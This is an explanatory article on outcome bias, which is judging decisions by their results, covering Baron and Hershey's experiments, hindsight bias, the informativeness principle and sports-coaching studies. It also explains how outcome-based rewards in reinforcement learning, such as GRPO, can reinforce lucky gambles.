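# Outcome bias: grading strategic decisions by their results

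## The difference between a good decision and a good result

Outcome bias is the tendency to grade a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome adds nothing relevant to what the grader already knows. A surgeon who takes a sensible risk and loses the patient gets a worse review than one who takes the same risk and saves the patient. The French logician Antoine Arnauld complained in 1662 that people who act as wisely as circumstances permit still get blamed for harm that comes through chance or "malicious opposition". Baron and Hershey (1988) quoted Arnauld in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* and found the bias in ratings of medical decisions and gambles. The same problem arises in grading advice, negotiations or policy recommendations, whether the grader is a person, an AI model or a fixed rule.

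Suppose an adviser's client has an offer worth 6 for certain, and the adviser must recommend accepting it or holding out for something better. Holding out has a 40% chance of bringing 12 and a 60% chance of bringing nothing, and everyone involved knows these odds. The expected value of a choice is the average it would bring over many repetitions, calculated by multiplying each possible result by its probability and adding the products. For holding out, it is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.8. Accepting always brings 6, so holding out is the worse choice by 1.2, even though it brings a better result than the offer 40% of the time.

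| Recommendation | What happens | Result | Expected value at the time of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | The client takes the offer | 6 | 6 |
| Hold out | A better offer comes (40%) | 12 | 4.8 |
| Hold out | No better offer comes (60%) | 0 | 4.8 |

The *result* is what happened after the decision, including the effects of chance. *Decision quality* is how good the choice was given the information and options available when the client had to choose. In the table, the result of holding out varies between 0 and 12 while its expected value stays at 4.8, because later events can't change the information the adviser had. The decision theorist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey also quote, called it "a very familiar elementary point" that a decision is a bet whose merit depends on the stakes and the odds.

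Expected value ranks the two options correctly only if each extra unit matters equally to the client. A client who goes bankrupt with anything less than 10 should hold out, since 6 will not save the business and 12 might. For a client who could not survive getting nothing, accepting is better by more than the difference of 1.2 suggests. Baron and Hershey judge a decision by both the probabilities of the possible results and how desirable each one is. The client in this example values every unit equally, so "accept" is the better recommendation whatever the result.

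Poker players call the mistake of judging a decision by its result "resulting", according to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials. The guide describes the correct play as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. This is slightly imprecise, because a good decision can lose more often than it wins if the wins are large enough. If holding out brought 20 instead of 12 when it succeeded, its expected value would be 8, and it would be the right recommendation even though it failed in six cases out of ten.

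### Two biases, two routes

Knowing the result of a decision can distort its grade in two ways, which Baron and Hershey drew as separate arrows in a diagram. It can change the grader's estimate of how probable that result was, which then changes the grade. It can also change the grade directly, even if that estimate stays the same.

The change in the estimate is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge an event as more predictable than it was because one knows that it happened. The classic demonstration is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Jerusalem read a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible endings. Students who were not told the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Those whose passage included a sentence saying that the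 British had won gave it 57.2%. The effect did not depend on the report being true. Students who were falsely told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38.4%, against 21.3% among those told no ending. Across 24 such comparisons in four historical and clinical cases, reporting an ending always raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

A shift of that size would be enough to reverse the verdict on the adviser. Holding out beats the offer once the chance of success passes 50%, because half of 12 is 6. If the adviser recommends holding out and the better offer arrives, a grader who never saw the original odds has to estimate them. If hindsight raises that estimate from 40% to 50.8%, the expected value of holding out rises from 4.8 to about 6.1. The grader then mistakes the worse choice for the better one because the probability is wrong,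 even though the arithmetic is right.

The effect has not replicated consistently, despite its fame. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication record for Fischhoff's paper, lists three attempts to repeat the work. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, with 890 participants in the study that repeated Fischhoff's second experiment. The other two attempts failed, and Seda and colleagues, who made one of them in 2025, concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. The 10.8 points are therefore better treated as an example of how hindsight can affect a grade than as a fixed amount to correct for.

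*Outcome bias*, in the strict sense, means letting the result change the grade of a decision when the result adds nothing relevant to what the grader already knows. Suppose a grader has the 40% in writing, accepts it, and can work out that 4.8 is less than 6. If this grader gives the recommendation to hold out 7 points out of 10 after the better offer comes but 3 out of 10 after it does not, the 4-point difference is outcome bias. It isn't due to hindsight, because the grader's estimate stayed at 40%.

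To isolate this direct effect, Baron and Hershey told their raters the probabilities and everything else relevant that the decision maker knew, so the result was the only extra information. A grader who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can reasonably use the result as evidence of it without being biased.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias also need different remedies. If the adviser writes down "40%" before the client acts, a later grader does not have to reconstruct the odds, which reduces hindsight bias considerably. The note does little against outcome bias, which by definition affects people who already know the odds. In most reviews of real decisions, the odds are vague and the result is vivid, so both biases can push the grade in the same direction.

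### How a grade becomes a reward

A person can dispute or ignore an unfair grade, but an AI model trained on grades is adjusted to fit them, fair or not. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training discussed here, the model makes many *runs*. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the result (many papers say "rollout"). Each run receives a number, the *reward*, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring runs more likely and the behaviour in low-scoring runs less likely.

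OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes how grades directly shape a model's training. The developer supplies prompts and a grader. The system samples several responses to each prompt, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to favor the responses that scored well. In the guide's worked example, the model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half the score comes from a fixed rule that checks a yes-or-no field against the reference answer, and half from a second AI model that rates the written explanation from 0 to 1. OpenAI is winding this service down and has closed it to new users, but the basic procedure is a general one. No step checks whether a response deserved its score, so if the grader gives lucky gambles high marks, training makes the model more likely to gamble.

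Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a training method that scores each run against other runs of the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from the run's own reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics problems, with 64 answers to each question, to avoid training a second large model to estimate the expected reward. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, calls it the "de facto" choice for training models to reason.

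The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the idea behind GRPO as comparing several answers to a single question. In the running example, suppose a model plays the adviser in four runs of the same prompt, and the reward is what the client ends up with. Two runs recommend accepting and earn 6 each. Two recommend holding out; one earns 12 and the other 0. The average is 6 and the standard deviation about 4.2, so the accepting runs score zero, the lucky gamble about +1.4 and the unlucky one about −1.4. Training on this group strengthens whatever the lucky run did and weakens whatever the unlucky run did, while the two runs that gave the right advice have no effect. In its simplest form, GRPO also gives the same score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a run, so training reinforces the reasoning behind the lucky gamble along with the recommendation.

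Over many such groups, the accepting runs do come out ahead, because both gambles fail in 36% of groups and both succeed in only 16%. But this correction works only if the model faces the same kind of choice often enough for the averages to show.

A result can also change a model's later behaviour without any training. Some agents built on language models write lessons from their own runs into a memory and read them before the next task. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) points out that when a sound decision fails by chance, the lesson written afterwards may steer later runs away from that decision, even if nobody has tampered with the memory.

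### Why strategic decisions are hard to grade by their results

Strategic decisions, such as selling a company or negotiating a treaty, are not repeated often enough for their results to reveal a bad policy. If the adviser's client faced the identical choice ten times, always holding out would still bring in more than always accepting about 17% of the time. Over a hundred identical choices, the figure would fall below 2%. In a 1986 paper on rational choice, Tversky and Kahneman listed the obstacles that keep managers, entrepreneurs and politicians from learning by experience: the most important decisions are unique; their results arrive late and are hard to trace to any one action; chance makes the feedback unreliable, especially when the result is improbable; and there is often no information about what another decision would have brought.

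In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) studied how organisations interpret their own history from infrequent events, and noted a tension between agreeing on an interpretation and getting it right. A board may agree that "we held out and it worked", but that account rests on a single result that had a 40% chance of happening.

Corporate acquisitions offer some evidence that judging decisions by their results can harm later decisions. Zollo (2009), in *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, examined mergers between US banks and found that they performed worse when managers believed their earlier acquisitions had been more successful. The relation was stronger in banks with more experience, and weaker in those that had systematically put their knowledge into words and written procedures or whose past deals had been more varied. This correlation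 cannot prove that misread results caused the poor mergers, since overconfidence from any source might produce it, but it does count against the assumption that people who make rare decisions will learn from their results in time. Zollo's explanation starts with the difficulty of judging objectively whether a merger's result was good at all, a problem that arises before anyone asks how much luck contributed.

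Other parties make it even harder to judge a decision by its result. In a real negotiation, the 40% in the running example would stand for somebody's choice rather than the chance in a lottery. The other side may come back with 12 because it had always planned to, because a rival bidder appeared, or because the adviser's client bluffed well. It may also walk away because it feels slighted. The adviser could have foreseen only some of this, and we can't tell from the final price how much was due to the adviser's skill and how much to the other side's mood, budget or mistakes.

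If the client accepts the 6, nobody finds out whether the 12 would have come. A critic can claim that it would have, and no observation can settle the matter. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) models this problem mathematically, with a government and its opposition as the main example. In each period the government chooses an option and the opposition recommends one, but the public sees only the result of the government's choice. One of the two is better informed, and the question is whether an outside observer who watches for long enough can tell which.

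If both sides choose or recommend what they think best, the record cannot show whether following the opposition would have brought better results. Babichenko therefore assumes that each side cares only about winning the observer's verdict, and studies rules that score every period and base the verdict on the average. Some such rule identifies the better-informed side if both sides commit at the same time, but no such rule works in general if one side sees the other's choice before moving. The order matters even in the simpler case with one safe and one risky option, which resembles the adviser's problem. A rule exists if the critic has to speak first, but not if the critic can wait for the decision, as happens with most criticism of governments and boards.

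Babichenko proved that, with two options and simultaneous choices, a scoring rule that identifies the better-informed side cannot secure more than half the welfare that the best decisions would bring, and a coin toss between the options already secures half. The proof assumes that decision makers care only about the verdict. Babichenko acknowledges that this assumption is extreme, and real officials have other motives. It fits a model in training more closely, since the training responds only to the reward.

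## How much one result says about a decision

A grader who ignores results altogether can also go wrong. Baron and Hershey accept that when a space shuttle explodes, an outsider who knows nothing else about it can reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody made a bad decision. Before calling a grade biased, we need to know how much the result should have changed it, which depends on what the grader already knows and how much more often good decisions succeed than bad ones.

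### Who knew what

Baron and Hershey sort information about possible results and their probabilities by who has it. Only the decision maker has *actor information* when deciding, only the judge (here the grader) has *judge information* when evaluating, and both have *joint information*. In the running example, the 40% is joint information and the arrival of the better offer is judge information. The adviser knew nothing that the grader doesn't, so the grader learns nothing about the decision from the result and should not change the grade.

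Suppose instead that the adviser had phoned a rival bidder before recommending that the client hold out, and the grader can't find out how the call went. If it went well, the chance of getting 12 was 80%, so holding out was worth 9.6 and was the right advice. If it went badly, the chance was still 40%. A grader who thinks the two equally likely should, once the better offer arrives, put the probability of a good call at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. If the offer doesn't arrive, the probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. Here the result is a fair reason to change the grade because it is evidence of what the adviser knew. As Baron and Hershey point out, though, it is not evidence of what the decision maker wanted, so a better offer does not suggest that the client needed one.

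Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, argued that a result can be a valid, though imperfect, sign of decision quality whenever the decision maker has, or should have, more information than the judge. For example, a bad result may indicate that an adviser didn't make a phone call they should have made.

The legal scholar Sanchirico quotes that claim in *Finding Error* (2003) and sets two conditions for using a result in this way. The other person may have been in a position to know the odds, and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. Sanchirico illustrates the size of the effect with two urns, one with 75 red balls and 25 black, the other with the proportions reversed. A coin toss decides which urn to use. One group privately sees a ball drawn and put back, then that group and a second group both see another draw, which is red. For the second group, the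 chance that the urn is the mostly red one is now 75%, so the chance that the first group's ball was red rises from 50% to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. In the same way, a microwave oven that blows up in a customer's kitchen is some evidence that others blew up in the manufacturer's laboratory. If a court could read the laboratory's complete records, the explosion in the kitchen would add nothing on that point.

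Sanchirico also warns that removing hindsight bias alone can make jurors' verdicts worse. If jurors give too little weight to the legitimate evidence an outcome provides, the bias may partly offset that error.

In 1992, Hershey and Baron criticised research that called judgment by results a bias without establishing that it was one. Lipshitz (1995) replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "good decisions bring good results" and "this result was good" to "this decision was good". Lipshitz added that researchers can study judgment by results without settling whether it is a bias. It is a fallacy to treat a good result as proof of a good decision, but the result is still evidence of one, though often very weak evidence, whenever good decisions succeed more often than bad ones. Hershey and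 Baron defended their view again, also in 1995.

A result can also inform the next decision without changing the grade of the last one. Someone who draws a card from a deck of unknown composition learns a little about its share of red cards, but learns nothing by drawing from an ordinary deck. Baron and Hershey used this difference in an experiment with 111 student raters. Each read about a fellow student who bet on drawing a red card, once from an ordinary deck and once from a "mystery deck" of unknown proportions. A win with the mystery deck was a reason to stay with it, and a loss was a reason to switch. The fellow student always switched, so when the mystery deck came first, the losing student had chosen better than the winning one. The raters' answers still tended to follow the results. After two wins, 13 became more willing to let the student decide for them and 1 became less willing.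 After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half did not change their answers.

### When the grader has all the evidence

A grader may have every document the decision maker had and still be unsure what the documents supported. The philosopher Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that the result is then also evidence about what they supported. In one of Hedden's examples, someone has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two ways to write one step of the statistical analysis. The first version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of the cancer, and the second gives 0.1%. Learning that an exposed person got the cancer should raise confidence in the first version, even though the original data haven't changed.

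In *Rationality in Hindsight*, Bronfman applies the argument to policy predictions. People whose forecasts fail often insist that the forecast was rational given the evidence at the time. They may be right, but Bronfman argues that the failure is still some evidence against their claim, because a forecast favoured by the evidence would probably have come true. One objection is that good reasoners should attend only to evidence about the question at hand, not to evidence about how well they are reasoning. Bronfman answers by imagining a drug that, in 99% of trials, has led people to absurd conclusions without their noticing. Anyone who learns that they have just taken it should become less confident in their conclusion, even if their reasoning happened to be perfect.

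These arguments narrow the definition of outcome bias, but its clearest cases still qualify. In the running example, the odds are in writing and the arithmetic takes one line, so the grader can tell how good the decision was without knowing the result. It is harder to tell when a policy decision was based on conflicting reports, and some adjustment for the result is then fair.

The adjustment should usually be small. Suppose a grader gives equal weight to two readings of the evidence, one putting the chance of success at 40% and the other at 60%, for an overall estimate of 50%. After a success, the probability that the more optimistic reading is correct rises to 60%, and the overall estimate rises to 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40%, or 52%. To justify a rise of 10.8 points, the average in Fischhoff's comparisons, a grader starting from 50% would have to give equal weight to readings as far apart as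 27% and 73%.

### From one success to a track record

The same arithmetic applies to judging advisers. Suppose a recommendation came from one of two advisers, and the grader doesn't know which. One is right 60% of the time, the other 50%, and each is equally likely to have written it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that it came from the better adviser once it has succeeded:

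P(better adviser | success) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 54.5%

A failure would lower the probability to about 44%. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the better adviser by 0.6 / 0.5, or 1.2, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Statisticians call these multipliers likelihood ratios. If the same adviser makes ten recommendations and six succeed, which is the better adviser's average record, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.22. The probability is then 55%, about the same as after a single success. Sixty successes in a hundred recommendations would raise it to 88%.

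A grader who doesn't know the two success rates in advance, and has to establish from the records that they differ, needs far more. Researchers commonly want a test that finds a difference only 5% of the time when there is none, and detects a real difference 80% of the time. For success rates p and q with an average of m, the number of decisions needed from each adviser is about

n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

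With rates of 60% and 50%, this comes to about 390 decisions each. An adviser who makes ten major recommendations a year would take 39 years to supply them. Larger differences in skill show up much sooner:

| Better adviser's success rate (the other's is 50%) | Probability of better adviser after one success | After one failure | Decisions needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 44% | about 390 |
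| 70% | 58% | 38% | about 93 |
| 90% | 64% | 17% | about 20 |

In the bottom row, a failure is much stronger evidence than a success because the better adviser rarely fails. Competent engineering should likewise make shuttle accidents very rare, so an inquiry after one makes sense. Holding out for a better offer often fails even when it is the right choice, so its failure is much weaker evidence of a mistake.

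All these figures assume that the decisions are equally hard and their results are independent. If ten recommendations all depend on the same rise in house prices, ten successes may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

An adviser chosen for having the best record in a large group may only have been lucky. Suppose 1,000 advisers each answer ten yes-or-no questions by guessing at even odds. Any one of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. That adviser may look like an expert but will still get only half of the next ten questions right on average. These advisers all take the same risks. When some take more risk than others, choosing the highest scorers also favours the risk-takers.

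Ten successes in a row multiply the odds of skill by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. If an adviser was equally likely to be guessing or to be right 60% of the time, the probability of skill rises to 86%. But even odds are the wrong starting point for somebody picked out of a crowd. If ten of the thousand advisers were right 60% of the time and the other 990 were guessing, an adviser with a perfect record would have only about a 6% chance of being one of the skilled ten. The same caution applies to a developer who tries a thousand prompts on ten cases and keeps the one with the best score.

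### Which signals should affect the reward

Economists face a similar problem when they design pay. An employer can't observe how hard an employee works, only a result that depends on both effort and chance. Paying for the result encourages effort but also exposes the employee to bad luck. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when extra information would improve such a contract. The answer, now called the informativeness principle, is that another signal is worth using if and only if it provides information about the employee's action that the existing measure doesn't. According to a later paper, *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, a standard textbook counts the principle among the few general results in this literature.

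Write *a* for the action, *x* for the existing measure and *y* for the further signal. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

The action appears only in the factor with *x*, so once the employer knows *x*, any remaining variation in *y* does not depend on what the employee did. In grading, *x* is a full record of the adviser's information, reasoning and recommendation, and *y* is the result. In the running example, holding out has a 40% chance of bringing 12 whether the adviser calculated carefully or tossed a coin, so the reward should not depend on whether it did. The unrecorded phone call leaves a gap in the record, so in that case the result deserves some weight.

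Holmström proved that any informative signal has positive value, however noisy, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use. The proof does not establish how large that value is. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), gives a formula for a simple case in which pay rises in proportion to the result. The best share of the result to pass on to the employee is 1 / (1 + rσ²c″), where r is the employee's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance due to luck, and c″ is how steeply the cost of extra effort rises. If r and c″ are both 1, the best share is a half when the variance is 1, and a tenth when it is 9. Aversion to uncertain income doesn't apply to a model in training, so the formula can't be used directly to set its rewards. But it does show that a result can be worth including in a contract even if it should get very little weight.

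A result may be evidence about a decision even when the size of the result is not. Holmström's example is burglary insurance. If precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglar takes, the customer should pay a fixed amount after any break-in and the insurer should cover the rest. Baron and Hershey are more willing to consider severity, because it is usually hard to find out what somebody knew and a worse accident may suggest greater negligence. The two positions are compatible, because severity is evidence of negligence only where more care would have limited the damage. A lost deal may be evidence of poor preparation, but how much money the client lost as a result often isn't.

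A better result can even be evidence of worse work. Suppose a careful adviser gets 10 in a good market and 4 in a bad one, while a careless adviser gets 8 and 2. Care adds 2 in either market. A grader who sees only the result should prefer a 4 to an 8, because only the careful adviser can get a 4 and only the careless one can get an 8. Holmström describes the general case, in which a high result mainly shows that times were good and, given good times, suggests that the employee slacked.

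Information about the market would prevent that confusion, and under the informativeness principle it belongs in the contract even though no adviser controls the market. One way to get it is to compare the adviser with others who faced the same conditions. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* notes that many companies don't make this comparison when they set chief executives' bonuses, and gives the example of oil companies when oil prices rise. But Holmström advises against entirely removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, because that would distort their investment decisions.

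The principle is also limited when a job has several parts, as an adviser's does. Holmström considers an employee who divides time between selling, which is easy to measure, and protecting the firm's reputation, which is not. The employer does best to offer no incentive for sales if the two tasks compete directly for the same hours, reputation is essential, and the employer can't measure it at all. An adviser rewarded for the price of each deal has a similar reason to neglect the goodwill that the client will need for the next deal.

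### Questions to answer before using a result

A grader can decide whether a result deserves any weight by answering these questions, preferably before learning what the result was:

- What might the decision maker have known, or should they have found out, that is missing from the record? If a note or an interview can fill the gap, get that first.
- If the record is complete, is there real doubt about what the evidence supported? With agreed odds and simple arithmetic, the result should get no weight.
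- How often would a good decision have led to this result, and how often would a bad one? If the two frequencies are close, the grade should barely move.
- Did this case come up for review because of its result? If so, how many similar decisions did nobody review?
- Could the decision have affected the size of the gain or loss, or only whether it happened?
- What else affected the result, and did other people face the same conditions?

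## How far results sway human graders

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 University of Pennsylvania students each read 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. The physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded. Another case, placed well apart in the questionnaire, was identical except that the man died.

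The students rated each decision from 3, for a clearly correct choice whose opposite would be inexcusable, to −3, for an inexcusable mistake. Zero meant that the opposite choice was equally good. Baron and Hershey told them to judge the quality of the thinking, but the physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, a good result raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points.

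This probably understates the effect, because many students remembered their first rating and repeated it. Overall, the students gave equal ratings in 46% of the pairs, rated the success higher in 44% and the failure higher in 9%. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven still rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

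### Gambles, predictions and cards

Baron and Hershey found the effect again in Experiment 2, in which 41 students also rated the arguments for and against each decision. These ratings let them test one explanation of the bias. In Experiment 3 they used gambles for money instead of medical cases, because someone reading a few lines about a patient may suspect that relevant facts are missing. Forty students rated choices between gambles. The instructions said that a fair roulette wheel decided every chance event and that the person choosing had the same information as the students.

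In one of these cases, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. Students who knew these odds rated his decision to gamble on a scale from −30 to 30, where positive ratings meant a good decision. Their ratings averaged 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across four such pairs of cases, the average gap was 9.9 points.

Results that never happened also affected the ratings. The man's decision to take the $200 received an average rating of 15.1 when he learned that the gamble would have failed, but 9.3 when he learned that he would have won $300. Similarly, in the running example, if the client accepts the 6 and the better offer turns out to have been on its way, a grader may mark down the adviser even though the advice was right.

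In Experiment 4, Baron and Hershey asked 29 students to rate a physician's decisions and to predict the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 (the least competent in the United States) to 100 (the most). They told the students that the physician never performed the operation, had no control over who did, and knew nothing relevant beyond what the students had read. Even after Baron and Hershey excluded the answers of anyone who thought results should count, good results raised the ratings of decisions by 2.9 points out of 60 and the predictions of competence by 3.4 points out of 100. These effects are small, but a grader who decides whom to consult again is predicting competence.

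In Experiment 5, the card-drawing study described in the previous section, each rater saw only wins or only losses, so none could notice that two cases differed only in the result. In the groups where the fellow student drew first from the ordinary deck, 5 raters became more willing to let a winner choose for them and none became less willing. After losses, 2 became more willing and 8 became less willing. Only one of the raters who showed the bias mentioned the result when explaining their answer.

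### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few to measure an effect's size well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read one version and had to correctly answer questions about the death rate and the result before rating the decision. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

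Psychologists often report such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings around them. When the physician made the decision, the averages were 1.81 and 0.45 and the spread (the two groups' combined standard deviation) was about 1.25, so d = 1.36 / 1.25 ≈ 1.1. When the patient decided, d was 0.77. If the ratings followed two bell curves of equal width, then at d = 1.1 a randomly chosen person who read about the success would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who read about the failure 78% of the time. The figure would be 71% at d = 0.77 and 50% with no effect.

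People mostly agreed that a successful operation had been the right choice, but their ratings varied more after a failure, with a standard deviation of 1.47 against 0.81. Neither this study nor the original included raters who weren't told the result, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from credit for success and how much from blame for failure.

Aiyer and colleagues still found an effect of d = 0.64 among people who said that results should not count, though the estimate is based on only 44 people (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). Few of the online raters held that view. When asked on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they should take the outcome into account, the online raters averaged more than 4, whereas seven of the eight students questioned in 1988 had said no. Most of the online raters were applying a standard they endorsed, at least when asked just after rating.

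The table converts the average gaps to a ten-point scale, which makes the studies easier to compare.

| Study | What people rated | Gap between good and bad results | Points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, Experiment 1 | Medical decisions | 0.70 out of 6 | 1.2 |
| Experiment 2 | Medical decisions | 3.5 to 5.0 out of 60 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Experiment 3 | Gambles | 9.9 out of 60 | 1.7 |
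| Experiment 4 | Medical decisions, hidden skill excluded | 2.9 out of 60 | 0.5 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | The bypass operation | 1.11 out of 6 | 1.8 |

The grader in the first section who gave 7 points after a success and 3 after a failure was therefore more biased than the average person in any of these experiments. But a gap of one or two points can still reorder candidates with similar grades.

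### Coaches who barely lost

Unlike raters in a questionnaire, who have nothing at stake, a professional coach may lose the job by being wrong. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011) studies how coaches revise their own strategies and models what outcome bias would look like in that setting.

In the model, a coach uses one of two game plans without knowing which suits the team better. The better plan produces an average winning margin of h points and the worse one an average of l, with the same standard deviation σ around both. The coach starts with some probability p that the current plan is the better one. After a game that ends with a margin of M (negative for a loss), Bayes' rule multiplies the odds p / (1 − p) by

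exp[(h − l)(2M − h − l) / 2σ²]

Once the margin is known, whether the team won or lost adds no information about the plan. A biased coach counts the result a second time, multiplying the odds by a factor θ after a win and dividing them by θ after a loss. If θ = 1, there is no bias.

Suppose h is 3, l is −3, σ is 12, and the coach is 55% confident in the current plan. A one-point win should raise that confidence to 56%, and a one-point loss should lower it to 54%. An unbiased coach would keep the plan in both cases and drop it only after losing by five points or more. If θ is 1.5, the one-point win raises confidence to 66% and the one-point loss lowers it to 44%, so the biased coach drops the plan after the narrow loss. This bias should therefore produce a jump in strategy changes at the line between winning and losing. A regression discontinuity design looks for such a jump by comparing cases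 just on either side of a line.

Lefgren and colleagues first looked for the jump in 5,661 games of American professional football over 25 seasons, measuring strategy by the share of passing plays. That share was more than twice as persistent from week to week after a win as after a loss, and it was still more persistent after narrow wins than after narrow losses. Coaches responded as strongly to expected results as to surprising ones. They even changed their attacking strategy based on how well the defence had played.

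The 2015 version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* uses professional basketball instead. Coaches again changed strategy more often after losses than after wins, even when the loss was narrow, expected or due to factors beyond the team's control. Public accounts agree on the direction of the effect but differ on its size. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price wrote that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Brigham Young University's *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again* put the rates at a quarter after narrow wins and a third after narrow losses, a relative increase of about 33%.

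Price also described a test using the other team's free throws, which a coach has almost no control over. When opponents made 80% of them instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the starting line-up for the next game. This effect is much smaller than that of narrowly losing rather than narrowly winning.

*Replication* (Meier, Flepp and Franck, 2023) found the jump again in men's professional basketball, and also in the top women's league, college basketball and American professional football. According to its published abstract, the bias has weakened over time in some instances.

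### Lucky goals and unlucky managers

Whether a shot that hits the goalpost goes in is close to pure chance. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) compared football players whose shots went in off the post with players who shot from similar places and did not score. In The Conversation, they reported that of more than 13,000 shots that hit the post or crossbar, 10,679 stayed out.

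In a statement from the University of Technology Sydney (2019), Page said that the two groups did not differ significantly in average performance. The scorers nevertheless got significantly more playing time in the next match and higher ratings from journalists and fans. Their advantage was larger when the goal was critical to the match and when the player was up-and-coming rather than established. We would expect a larger advantage for up-and-coming players if graders treat a lucky goal as information, since they know less about newcomers.

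Luck also affects which football managers keep their jobs. In *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024) studied 149 dismissals in Europe's five leading leagues between 2016 and 2021. They measured luck by injuries to opponents' key players, defined as those who had started more than 90% of the games available to them. They counted a team as lucky if it had benefited from more of these absences so far that season than the median team in its league.

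Across 14,458 observations, each of one team in one match, a one-standard-deviation increase in luck (about 1.6 more absent opponents) reduced the chance of dismissal by 0.28 percentage points per match. That is a fall of roughly 28% from the average chance of about 1%. Nearly all of the effect came from bad luck, and good luck had no detectable influence. Jedelhauser and colleagues state that one standard deviation more bad luck raised the chance of dismissal by about 52%, but the coefficient they report implies about 36%.

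Bad luck also raised a manager's chance of dismissal more when the team stood below where it had finished the previous season. Each absence fewer than the median raised that chance by about 0.5 percentage points per match for a team level with its previous finish, and the same estimates imply about 1.3 points for a team five places below it.

A later study, *For What It's Worth* (van Ours, 2025), examined 264 replacements in the same five leagues from 2017/18 to 2024/25. The points a team had won in its last three matches predicted replacement in every league. How well it had played in those matches, estimated from the quality of the chances it created and allowed, was a significant predictor only in Germany.

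Clubs won 0.24 to 0.42 more points per match after replacing a manager whose recent results had been no better than the team's play deserved. Van Ours attributes the improvement to regression to the mean. An unusually bad run is partly bad luck, so results tend to return to normal whoever is in charge. The before-and-after comparison can't establish this alone, but van Ours cites earlier work by Flepp and Franck, who found that teams recovered from a run of bad luck whether or not they changed managers. A board that had replaced its manager could easily take the improvement as proof that it had acted wisely.

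### Could the graders have been right?

A result can be fair evidence of what a decision maker knew, so perhaps these graders were inferring skill or information that the record left out. In the bypass case, a reader may suppose that the physician had noticed something encouraging about the patient or had also performed the surgery. Aiyer and colleagues used almost the same wording and found that the result moved ratings by 1.36 points when the physician decided but by 0.86 when the patient did. Patients are less likely to have special medical knowledge, so inferences about hidden knowledge may explain part of that difference. People may also blame professionals more.

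Other designs leave much less room for the objection, though each has a weakness of its own.

| Evidence | Why the result reveals little about skill | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles and ordinary card deck | A fair wheel or a checked deck settles the result | Raters may not believe the description |
| Physicians who don't operate | Physician and rater have the same information | Raters may not believe the description |
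| Narrow wins and losses | Coaches know their own plans and the exact margin | Coaches may change players to satisfy owners or fans |
| Shots off the post | Shots from similar places, by players of similar performance | A goal may raise the scorer's confidence |
| Injuries to opponents | A manager does not control them | Boards may not have kept count |
| Recent points in football | The analysis also includes quality of play | Points may reflect finishing skill that the measure misses |

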